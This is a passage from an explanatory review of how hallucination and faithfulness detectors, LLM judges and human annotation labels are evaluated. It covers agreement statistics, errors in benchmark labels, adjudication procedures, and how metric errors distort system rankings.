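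GPT-5-mini's result is partly due to reasoning before it answers, which raised its average span F1 from 0.425 to 0.498. With reasoning, the much smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 0.298 to 0.442, and OLMo 3 improved from 0.383 to 0.425, although the two OLMo figures come from differently trained versions of the model.

Reasoning reduced different kinds of mistake in Qwen and OLMo. Without reasoning, Qwen wrongly marked words in many faithful outputs. Its average score on faithful outputs rose from 0.13 to 0.67 with reasoning. OLMo marked too little without reasoning. With it, OLMo's score on outputs with errors rose from 0.28 to 0.39.

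Huang and Lane's results contain exceptions to their claim that reasoning helped every model on every task. With reasoning, Qwen's score fell slightly on biographies and translations, and OLMo's fell from 0.670 to 0.539 on questions with a supporting text.

### Errors that GPT-5-mini missed

With reasoning, GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 7,542 (75%) of the 10,066 spans that annotators had marked. It missed the other 2,524. Huang and Lane had another model, GPT-5.4, sort the missed spans into five categories.

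| Category | Share of missed spans | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% | The source supports the span, or the span is only a fragment |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% | A single case becomes a general rule |
| Unsupported detail | 11% | A restaurant with no data on its atmosphere becomes "casual" |
| Misattribution | 7% | A fact about one person is applied to another |
| Subjective language | 3% | The output calls a place "cozy" without support |

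If GPT-5.4's classifications are correct, about 1,600 of the missed spans are not errors, and GPT-5-mini missed only about 11% of the real errors. However, nobody checked the classifications by hand. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini are both OpenAI models and may overlook the same errors.

Span boundaries are also uncertain. According to *Enoki* (2026), annotators often mark a whole phrase when only a small part of it is wrong. This lowers the span F1 of a judge instructed to mark as few words as possible, even when the judge finds the error.

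### Agreement and cost in September 2026

Kochelka and colleagues compared newer judges with human annotators. They used sentences that nine language models had written from short lists of facts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany. Some of the facts were true, some had been altered, and some were about fictional people and places.

The researchers graded 540 outputs themselves and used the results to improve the judge's instructions. They then graded another 108 to test the finished instructions. The table shows weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between grades of 5 and 3 counts four times as much as one between 5 and 4.

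| Judge | Kappa, 540 outputs | Kappa, 108 new outputs | Identical grades, new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

The first four judges are too close to rank on 108 outputs. DeepSeek did much worse on the new outputs, even though Kochelka and colleagues had developed the instructions with it. The human grades also have weaknesses, since each output has only one final grade and none of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian.

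The full study had 102,492 outputs to grade. Kochelka and colleagues found Claude Opus 5 too expensive at that scale and chose Kimi K3, though they give no prices. More reasoning also costs more. On the 540 outputs, GPT-5.6 Sol used 75,536 reasoning tokens at the high setting and 35,596 at the low one. Agreement was better at the high setting on these outputs but not on the new ones.

Kochelka and colleagues studied whether models are less faithful to facts that conflict with what they learned in training, and the choice of judge could have changed their conclusion. DeepSeek graded outputs based on altered facts 0.177 points lower than those based on true facts, while Kimi graded them only 0.049 points lower.

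Even the small difference between Kimi's grades for true and altered facts may come from errors in its grading. On the outputs that people had graded, Kimi's grades were 0.35 points too high for true facts and 0.16 points too high for altered ones. These errors differ by 0.19 points, which is more than the difference in Kimi's grades.

The two judges also differed in the types of error they reported. Outside Upper Sorbian, Kimi reported about a third as many hallucinations as DeepSeek but three to four times as many omissions. Counts of errors by type may therefore depend as much on the judge as on the outputs.

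### Results for the newest judges

In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 2,675 outputs from RAGTruth. They compared it with decision models, which choose among fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The table includes two such models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider.

| Judge | Unfaithful outputs missed | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
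|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
| Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 |

All three judges have nearly the same balanced accuracy but make different mistakes. GPT-6 Sol misses few unfaithful outputs, but only about 64% of the outputs it flags are actually unfaithful, compared with 92% for Decider. GPT-6 Sol may suit a first screening before human review, though reviewers would spend less time on false alarms with Decider.

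GPT-6 Sol's confidence is a poor guide to which of its verdicts need checking. Across five kinds of hallucination, it gave a probability of at least 90% to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of the wrong ones. The decision models were less overconfident. When Liu, Xue and colleagues passed Decider's least confident verdicts to a second decision model, balanced accuracy on RAGTruth rose to 84.6%, still at a small fraction of GPT-6 Sol's cost.

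A judge's agreement with people can be misleading when errors are rare. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge labeled all 105 responses from recent models as faithful, so it agreed with the researchers on 102 of them but missed all three inaccuracies.

*EJAI* (2026) reports a similar case, in which raters and two judges checked 185 claims in answers about data centres and the environment. GPT-4o agreed with the raters 90.0% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.1%, while the raters agreed with each other 88.6% of the time. But GPT-4o flagged only 3.8% of the claims, compared with 9.5% for the raters and 13.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with 90.5% of the raters' labels.

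Agreement also depends on how clear the task is. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a judge based on the older Qwen-2.5 agreed with the majority of five annotators on all 100 outputs. Each source contained a planted claim, so the judge only had to check how the output treated that claim.

The newer Claude Fable 5.1 agreed less often with the annotator in a harder task. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) had it label statements about cities and found 85.0% agreement (kappa 0.685). Many disagreements were over general statements, such as the claim that convenience stores offer little fresh produce. The annotator accepted these as inferences from the source, but Claude labelled them as outside knowledge.

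The best detectors also have similar scores on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark of eleven collections. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists five decision models at the top of the benchmark's public ranking in November 2026, with average balanced accuracies of 78.5% to 79.5%. These accuracies cannot be compared with the macro-F1 scores for FaithLens. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which their company sells, combines three models and also scored 79.5%. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the full system scored 80.0%, and one of its three models, an unnamed general language model, scored 79.6% by itself.

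Combining models helped most on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries have several sentences and often only one wrong detail. The system caught 33 of the 57 unfaithful summaries there, while one of its decision models alone caught 21. The additional errors it caught were mostly substitutions, such as swapped sides or a wrong time or quantity, and it found many of them by checking one sentence at a time.

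## Errors in the human labels

All the agreement figures for metrics and detectors are computed as if the human labels were correct. If annotators miss errors, a detector that finds them gets a lower score. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries contain errors, but the annotators notice only 15. A perfect detector flags all 20, and five of its flags count as false alarms, so its precision is 0.75. A worse detector that misses the same five summaries as the annotators gets a perfect score.

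*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found many overlooked errors in DeFacto, a collection of annotated summaries. A language model suggested errors that the original annotators had not recorded, and the researchers accepted or rejected each suggestion. Of 500 summaries labelled faithful, 128 turned out to contain errors and 284 kept that label. The researchers removed the other 88 because they could not decide whether those summaries were faithful. Across all the summaries they checked, the number of recorded errors rose by 31%.

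### Averaging bias

Under the usual rule, a summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspect that annotators do not always apply this rule when they give a whole summary one label. If two of its three sentences are faithful, the summary may seem faithful overall. If each faithful sentence scores 1 and each unfaithful one scores 0, the usual rule gives this summary the minimum score, 0, but an annotator with averaging bias responds to the mean, 0.67.

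Many collections have no human labels for individual sentences, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence. They then measured whether each summary's human label correlated better with the minimum or the mean of these verdicts.

If the models made no mistakes and the annotators followed the strict rule, the minimum would always equal the human label, giving a correlation of 1. The mean would do slightly worse. For summaries of M sentences, each faithful with probability p, its correlation with the label would be

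ρ = √(M pᴹ⁻¹(1 − p) / (1 − pᴹ)),

which is 0.95 for three sentences and p = 0.9. If the mean does as well as the minimum, the annotators are probably not following the rule.

Mistakes by the models could also make the mean overtake the minimum, because one false flag in a three-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how often a model could misjudge a sentence before this would happen even with strict annotators. The limit was 17.5% for the AggreFact-CNN collection and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, any error rate below 50% was acceptable. To estimate the real error rates, they labelled every sentence in 25 summaries from each collection. The estimates ranged from 10% to 29%, each below the limit for its collection.

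The table shows the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five models. The last column comes from a manual review of sentences that all five models flagged in summaries labelled faithful.

| Collection | Models for which the mean did better | Minimum | Mean | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
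| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

In one confirmed error, a summary put Barcelona six points clear at the top of the league, but the article said the manager was six games away from winning the title.

The small gaps on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm do not show that their labels are strict. In a simulation with perfect sentence verdicts, the mean led by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN when averaging produced 60% of the labels. On DiverSumm, the gap was zero when averaging produced 40% of them.

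The manual review is good evidence that some summaries labelled faithful contain false sentences. It is less clear that averaging is the cause. HaluEval gives the clearest statistical result, but its creators assumed that the human-written reference summaries were faithful, and no annotator checked them. More than half of AggreFact-Other comes from a dataset in which experts judged answers claim by claim, so a missed error there is more likely an oversight than the result of judging the answer as a whole.

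The check on the models' error rates is also weaker than it seems. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, the 95% confidence intervals for all five models extend above the 17.5% limit on AggreFact-CNN, and three extend above the 32.2% limit on AggreFact-Other. This contradicts their statement that even the intervals lie below the limits. The estimates for AggreFact-Other rest on only 28 usable sentences.

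The manual review covered at most 25 summaries per collection, and the reviewer could tell which sentences the models had flagged. At least three of the five confirmed errors in DiverSumm were leftover boilerplate, such as "This report will be updated as events warrant." Boilerplate does not belong in a summary, but it hardly counts as a false claim about the source.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the bias within single sentences. They split sentences that people had already labelled into about five claims each, and the mean again did better than the minimum for every model. In one sentence labelled faithful, only the number of a council resolution was wrong. But when the researchers reviewed 20 sentences in which all five models had flagged a claim, they confirmed only nine errors. The minimum could therefore have done worse because the models flagged correct claims, rather than because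 the annotators missed errors.

### Adjudicating disputed labels

Other researchers have used language models to choose labels for people to recheck. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, ran GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two adjudicators then chose new labels for cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and 100 of 242 in SummEval.

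When both models' labels differed from the original label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. The table separates errors the original annotators may have missed from those they may have marked wrongly.

| Original label | Verdict of both models | QAGS-C: models upheld | SummEval: models upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Unfaithful | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
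| Unfaithful | Faithful | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |

The adjudicators accepted nearly every error that both models had flagged. But they were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the original label, each model's explanation and the exact words it had marked. A specific explanation can help a reader notice a real error, but it can also make a harmless rewording look like one. The adjudicators also had no shared definition of hallucination.

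The procedure for breaking ties favoured the models too. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussing a case, the label went to a vote among them, the two models and the original label. When both models opposed the original label, one adjudicator's support was enough to overturn it by three votes to two.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE and compared the original labels with the combined predictions of four language models. These differed on 182 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled those examples without seeing the original label or the models' prediction, and agreed with the models on 84 of them (46%).

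Hiding the models' reasons may explain part of the difference from 71% and 87%, but the models were also older, and two were small. When confidence in the combined verdict was above 95%, the experts sided with it over two thirds of the time.

Even blind review found 6% to 21% of the labels in each dataset to be wrong. The rate was 17% for the summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated in 2020. Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.93 and moved it from third to first among nine detectors. DeBERTa, a smaller model, fell from second to eighth. It had been trained on uncorrected labels from the same datasets, so it may have scored well on the uncorrected test by repeating the annotators' mistakes. However, GPT-4 was one of the models used to choose which labels to recheck, which probably helped its ranking.

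### Labels in LLM-AggreFact

The same problem affects LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark on which developers have compared MiniCheck, FaithLens and many other detectors. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, checked 1,749 claims from its eleven collections and three others:

1. Four language models judged whether each document supported the claim.
2. If at least one model disagreed with the human label, another model assessed the reasoning behind the verdict. This left 344 claims.
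3. Two of the paper's authors read each claim and judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

Of the 1,749 claims, 117 were classified as mislabelled, 159 as ambiguous and 68 as mistakes by the models. The mislabelled and ambiguous claims make up about 16% of the total.

This percentage does not apply to the full benchmark. Seo and colleagues had already removed many unsuitable claims, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. They had also balanced the numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and did not read the claims on which all four models agreed with the label.

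Most of the corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported. In the CNN/DailyMail collection, supported claims rose from 47 to 62. Unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21, partly because Seo and colleagues removed ambiguous claims. The way each study chose cases can explain why these results seem to conflict with the evidence that annotators miss errors. Zhang and colleagues instructed their models to reject doubtful sentences and reviewed only summaries labelled faithful, so they could find only missed errors. Seo and colleagues used models that accepted most of the ambiguous claims, so they were more likely to find labels that were too strict. Annotators make both kinds of mistake, and neither study shows which is more common.

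The corrections also changed the ranking of the detectors. A version of MiniCheck improved its score from 73.4 to 81.2 but fell from second to fifth of nine because several general models improved more. OpenAI's o1, for example, went from 72.7 to 85.4. Seo and colleagues left the four models that had selected the claims out of the ranking, but the remaining general models may make similar judgments and benefit from the same corrections.

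With changes this large, small differences on the uncorrected benchmark mean little, including the one-percentage-point spread among the five decision models at the top of its public ranking.

### Checking the same translation twice

The annotators in these studies may have disagreed with the original labels because they had different standards. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having some professional translators review their own work. The translators first marked errors in translated news under the MQM scheme. They then reviewed a set of existing marks, and could keep, change or delete each one or add new ones. They were not told whether the marks were their own, another translator's or an automatic system's.

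The table gives the results as percentages of the number of existing marks.

| Existing marks from | Languages | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | Chinese–English | 81.3 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 30.1 |
| Same translator | English–German | 83.4 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 41.0 |
| Another translator | Chinese–English | 61.9 | 12.8 | 25.3 | 59.2 |
| Another translator | English–German | 67.3 | 11.7 | 20.9 | 54.6 |
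| Automatic system | Chinese–English | 48.0 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 173.8 |
| Automatic system | English–German | 47.5 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 202.1 |

For every 100 errors they had marked, English–German translators on average deleted about 10 on a second look and marked 41 new ones. The first pass therefore found only about 90 of the 131 errors in the final version, or 69%. The translators also added many marks to the automatic ones, because the automatic systems had found far fewer errors.

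Riley and colleagues also tested whether the second pass improved agreement between translators who had not seen each other's marks, since marking more errors does not necessarily make the labels better. For English–German, two translators agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another about 57% of the time after one pass, and 65% when both sets of marks had been through a second pass. For Chinese–English, agreement rose from about 53% to 57%.

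A second pass can also preserve mistakes. Riley and colleagues marked random words as major errors and mixed these false marks with real ones. On average, translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. One translator kept 78.8% of them. If professionals accept random marks this often, reviewers are likely to accept at least some mistaken suggestions that come with a plausible explanation.

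### Oversight and disagreement

When translators recheck their own annotations and mark more errors, they probably overlooked those errors the first time. In other cases, annotators disagree about whether the same words are wrong. Further checking can correct oversights, but it will not settle disagreements about what counts as an error.

The ambiguous claims found by Seo and colleagues show how such disagreements arise. More than a third depended on indirect or incomplete information in the document, and about 30% on vague wording. Others required outside knowledge. Only a reader who knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United could call one of them supported. In some cases, it was unclear whether rounding a number, such as 1000.3 to 1000, counts as an error.

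Ambiguous claims make poor test questions. On the ambiguous set, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. The scores are this low partly because each claim was included after at least one model had disagreed with its label. But the two models that did best on the clear claims also agreed with each other on only 69% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 85% of the clear ones.

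Sometimes the definition alone decides the label, as with the correct but unsupported year in the summary about the London mayoral election. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied the same problem in answers to factual questions that come with a short reference answer. Their human labels did not count correct additions as hallucinations, and two annotators agreed well (kappa 0.81). Most of the language models they tested as judges agreed better with these labels when the models' instructions used the same definition. A judge can therefore appear inaccurate because it applies a different definition from the one the annotators used.

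Discussion helps to separate oversight from disagreement. The two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues initially disagreed on 24% of the examples they both labelled, but on only 7% after discussing them. One expert may have persuaded the other in some cases, but most of the initial differences were evidently not firm.

Annotators may agree poorly because some overlook changes or because they disagree about which changes matter, and a low agreement score does not distinguish between the two. Either could explain the alpha of 0.2 for substitutions in the study by Devaraj and colleagues. The same uncertainty applies to SHAM-Bench, where another model classified 64% of the spans that GPT-5-mini missed as labelling errors.

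### Better ways to label

Asking annotators for a verdict on every sentence should prevent them from averaging across a summary. Researchers can then apply the strict rule themselves, labeling a summary unfaithful if any of its sentences is flagged. But this rule magnifies false alarms. If annotators wrongly flag 2% of faithful sentences, and these errors are independent, about 18% of faithful ten-sentence summaries will be mislabeled.

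Sentence labels therefore need more than one annotator. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* used several annotators for TRIVIA+, a collection of answers based on long documents. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, while labels on which two annotators agreed were right 89% of the time. For part of the collection, two people labelled each sentence, and up to four more labelled it if the first two disagreed. This concentrates the extra work on difficult sentences, but if the first two annotators both miss an error, nobody checks the sentence again.

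A second pass by the same person or another can find some of these missed errors. Planting a few false error marks, as Riley and colleagues did, would show which reviewers accept marks too easily.

Language models can suggest errors for people to check, but they should not decide the labels of a test set. In TRIVIA+, a detector built by prompting a language model with a few examples had an F1 of 0.929 when tested on labels from a language model, but only 0.692 on human labels. The detector and the labeling model probably made many of the same mistakes.

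Error suggestions from models are also incomplete. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models most often missed details that were true but absent from the source. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o detected 88% of the false details. People therefore still need to look for true but unsupported details without relying on a model's list.

Blind adjudication is the safest option for disputed labels. Adjudicators should record their own verdict before they see the original label or a model's reasons, and they should have no stake in the result. In all three adjudication studies, the adjudicators were among the papers' authors. Adding a random sample of undisputed examples would also help, because adjudicators could not then assume that something was wrong with every text. Researchers could also use the sample to estimate the errors that both annotators and models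 miss, which these studies could not measure.

Examples that remain debatable after discussion need their own label, like the "questionable" class in FaithBench. Researchers can then report results with and without these examples instead of forcing a yes-or-no label on them.

Except for the work on translation, these studies re-examined only whether the source supports the output. To find omissions, annotators, like automatic metrics, need a separate check that starts from the source.

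## Comparing models by their metric scores

Developers often use a metric to choose between systems rather than to check single outputs. They run each system on the same texts and rank the systems by average score. A metric that misjudges many outputs can still produce the right ranking, but only if its errors cancel out.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the correct score is 0.60 for each of one system's outputs and 0.65 for each of another's, and a metric's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25. If a developer compares one output from each system, the better system scores higher only 56% of the time. With 400 outputs from each, the better system has the higher average 99.8% of the time. This is because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs, in this case to 0.25/√400, or 0.0125.

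A systematic error does not shrink as more outputs are scored. If the metric also scores every output of the weaker system 0.06 too high, that system's average will settle at 0.66 and it will rank first. Scoring more outputs will only make this wrong ranking more certain. An error that raises both averages equally leaves the ranking unchanged, so only a difference in error between the two systems can distort it.

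*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) compared ROUGE-L with human judgements of answers to questions. The two correlated well across systems, but the correlation across one system's answers was only 0.31. With 0.5 as the passing score, 56% of the answers were correct but failed, usually because their wording differed from the reference, while only 1.3% were incorrect but passed. Such errors cancel out when comparing systems only if the systems' correct answers differ from the references to a similar degree.

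A metric's errors may stop cancelling out when developers optimise for the metric. Chaganty and colleagues cite a summarisation competition in which systems eventually matched the ROUGE scores of human-written summaries, although human ratings of the systems had hardly improved.

### SARI scores and error rates

The simplification systems that Devaraj and colleagues tested show how much a ranking by metric score can differ from a ranking by errors. The table gives each system's Wikilarge score on SARI, a metric that rewards edits matching a reference, and the percentage of its outputs that annotators found free of each type of error.

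| System | SARI | No insertion error | No deletion error | No substitution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 49.7 | 89.1 | 57.5 | 71.1 |
| ControlTS | 42.3 | 88.8 | 47.8 | 81.5 |
| EditNTS | 40.4 | 94.3 | 55.0 | 88.5 |
| Dress | 34.9 | 91.9 | 42.6 | 84.4 |
| T5 | 34.9 | 96.8 | 81.6 | 97.6 |

Dress and T5 have the same SARI, but T5's outputs are free of deletion errors almost twice as often. Access has the highest SARI and the most substitution errors, so a developer who chose by SARI alone would have picked the system that most often altered facts. These differences in error rates are too large to be due to chance, even with so few labelled outputs per system. Across the five systems, the rank correlation between SARI and the share of outputs without substitution errors is −0.82, but five systems are too few to show a general pattern.

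A system can easily avoid errors by changing very little, so an error-free output can still deserve a low SARI score. In the earlier example, the source was "Officials inaugurated the bridge on Tuesday" and the reference was "Experts said officials opened the bridge". A system that returns the source unchanged makes no errors, but it adds and deletes nothing, so F_add and F_del are both 0. F_keep is 0.67, which makes SARI only 0.22. This low score is fair because the output is no easier to read than the source.

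SARI and error counts measure different things, and a good simplification must do well on both. T5's low error rates on Wikilarge may come partly from leaving sentences unchanged, since annotators did not rate how much simpler the outputs were. On Newsela, the two measures conflict less. T5 has the highest SARI there (38.6, against 36.3 for EditNTS and 34.5 for Dress) and the most outputs without substitution errors (92.4%, against 64.4% and 67.4%). A developer could exclude systems that make too many errors and then compare the rest on simplicity.

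### Measured and true error rates

If a detector counts the errors instead of annotators, its own mistakes can change the ranking. Let r be the true share of a system's outputs that are unfaithful, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false alarm rate. The detector correctly flags a share s of the unfaithful outputs, which is rs of all outputs. It also wrongly flags a share f of the faithful ones, which is (1 − r)f of all outputs. The measured error rate is the sum:

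p = rs + (1 − r)f.

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs from each of two invented systems, with f = 0.05 for both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful outputs | 200 | 300 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Unfaithful outputs flagged | 160 | 120 |
| Faithful outputs flagged | 40 | 35 |
| Measured error rate | 0.20 | 0.155 |

System B makes 50% more errors than System A but gets a better score. System A's measured rate is exactly right only because 40 false alarms happen to cancel out 40 missed errors. Mistakes also partly cancelled out in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a language model judged whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. It made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which changed the measured rate by only 0.04.

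A detector can have different sensitivities for two systems if they make the same kinds of error in different proportions. Suppose it catches 90% of insertions and 30% of substitutions. If five sixths of system A's errors are insertions and the rest are substitutions, its sensitivity for A is 0.80. If the proportions are reversed for system B, its sensitivity for B is 0.40. This could realistically happen, because many metrics catch insertions more easily than substitutions.

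False alarm rates can also differ between systems, since some metrics penalise harmless rewording. Suppose two systems each make errors in 10% of outputs, and the detector catches 80% of those outputs. The second system paraphrases more, so the detector wrongly flags 12% of its faithful outputs but only 2% of the first system's. The measured error rates are then 9.8% and 18.8%, which makes the second system appear nearly twice as unfaithful.

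If s and f are the same for both systems, the measured gap is

p_A − p_B = (r_A − r_B)(s − f).

The order is then correct whenever s is larger than f, but the measured gap is smaller than the true one. With s = 0.80 and f = 0.05, a true gap of 0.10 appears as 0.075.

Error rates measured with different detectors are not comparable. If a system made errors in 5% of its outputs, and GPT-6 Sol and Decider were as accurate on those outputs as they were on RAGTruth, the measured error rate would be 32% with GPT-6 Sol and 6.5% with Decider.

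### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for r gives the true rate:

r = (p − f)/(s − f).

The corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.20 for system A and (0.155 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05) = 0.30 for system B. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models as judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

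Researchers estimate s and f by having people label some of the outputs the detector has judged. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly judged 3 of the other 94 to be similar. With these figures, a measured rate of 10% is corrected to 8.1%. The correction assumes that GPT-5.4 is equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs in the study.

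Applying one estimate of s and f to several systems is riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this works only if the judge has the same error rates on every system. Correcting system B's rate with system A's sensitivity would give 0.14 instead of 0.30. Combining the labels from both systems does not help much. The detector flags 280 of their 500 unfaithful outputs, a sensitivity of 0.56, which gives corrected rates of 0.29 for A and 0.21 for B, still in the wrong order.

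A metric's accuracy can also change with the subject of the texts. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested translation metrics on biomedical texts. Metrics trained on human ratings of texts on other subjects had a much smaller advantage over word-overlap metrics there than on familiar texts. Training one metric, COMET, on an additional 1,000 biomedical ratings raised its correlation with human judgements of single segments from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

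The correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close, because it divides by their difference. For system B, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate changes the corrected rate by almost 0.03. Uncertainty in s has an even larger effect. If annotators label 100 of system B's outputs, about 30 will be unfaithful, and the detector will flag about 12 of these. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity then runs from about 0.22 to 0.58, which corresponds to corrected rates from 0.20 to about 0.60. The 100 human labels alone would give a narrower interval, from 0.21 to 0.39, so a developer would get a better estimate by using only those labels.

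The formula can return impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled titles from outside one of its catalogues, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in automated customer transactions. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases and raises no false alarms, the true rate is about 50%. But on one batch, the judge reported no defects, and no correction could recover the 23 that people found.

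### An automatic ranking that mostly agreed with people

FaithBench offers evidence that automatic rankings can work even when detectors do badly on single outputs. Its annotators labelled hallucinations in difficult summaries written by ten language models. Bao and colleagues compared the results with a public leaderboard from the company Vectara, which ranks models using an automatic detector. The table shows the percentage of each model's summaries with an unwanted hallucination, and the model's rank in FaithBench and on the leaderboard.

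| Model | Unwanted hallucinations | Human rank | Leaderboard rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Phi-3 mini | 63.9 | 7 | 8 |
| Command R | 73.8 | 10 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.9 | 8 | 10 |

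The squared differences in rank add up to 16, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × 16/990, or 0.90. If questionable summaries also count as unfaithful, it rises to 0.96. Yet the balanced accuracy of Vectara's own detectors on the FaithBench summaries was 49.0% to 55.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The choice of texts partly explains this contrast. FaithBench contains summaries on which detectors disagreed, whereas the leaderboard also covers easier ones, where its detector is probably more accurate. The result therefore shows that a ranking based on ordinary summaries can agree with human labels on difficult ones, but not that a detector can rank models using only the difficult ones.

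The ten models also differ widely, which makes them easier to rank. The leaderboard correctly separates the six models with rates below 55% from the four with rates above 63%, but its order among those four has a correlation of 0 with the human order. The human order within each group is also uncertain, because the percentages imply only 61 summaries per model, and at that sample size gaps of less than about 18 percentage points could be due to chance.

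The leaderboard's ranking of Claude 3.5 Sonnet may reflect a systematic error. Annotators ranked the model fourth, while the leaderboard ranked it sixth. In 21.3% of its summaries, the worst problem was a benign addition, which readers would accept but a detector may flag. If benign additions count as errors, Claude's human rank falls to a tie for seventh. Another automatic ranking, by the company Galileo, put Claude first among proprietary models.

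### Rankings of translation systems

Human rankings can have systematic errors too. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, runs a competition in which people rate translations. Freitag and colleagues compared the original ratings of some 2020 entries with the MQM scores from their professional translators. For English to German, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.43. A human translation that linguists had deliberately paraphrased rose from tenth to third, and the system eTranslation rose from ninth to sixth. Freitag and colleagues think the earlier raters preferred literal translations, which are easier to check.

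The changes were even larger for Chinese to English. One human translation had ranked last among the nine entries with original ratings, but the translators placed it above all the machine translations. The system DiDi_NLP fell from second to eighth among the same nine.

Automatic metrics agreed better with the translators than with the original raters. For English to German, their average correlation with the MQM ranking of machine translation systems was 0.64 by Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. The correlation was only 0.23 on single segments, as expected if many scoring errors average out across segments. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the ranking, the system-level correlation fell to 0.12. The metrics ranked the machine translations fairly well but did not give higher scores to the human translations, which were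 better.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. Human evaluation placed it considerably lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. The task's organisers conclude that automatic scores are biased.

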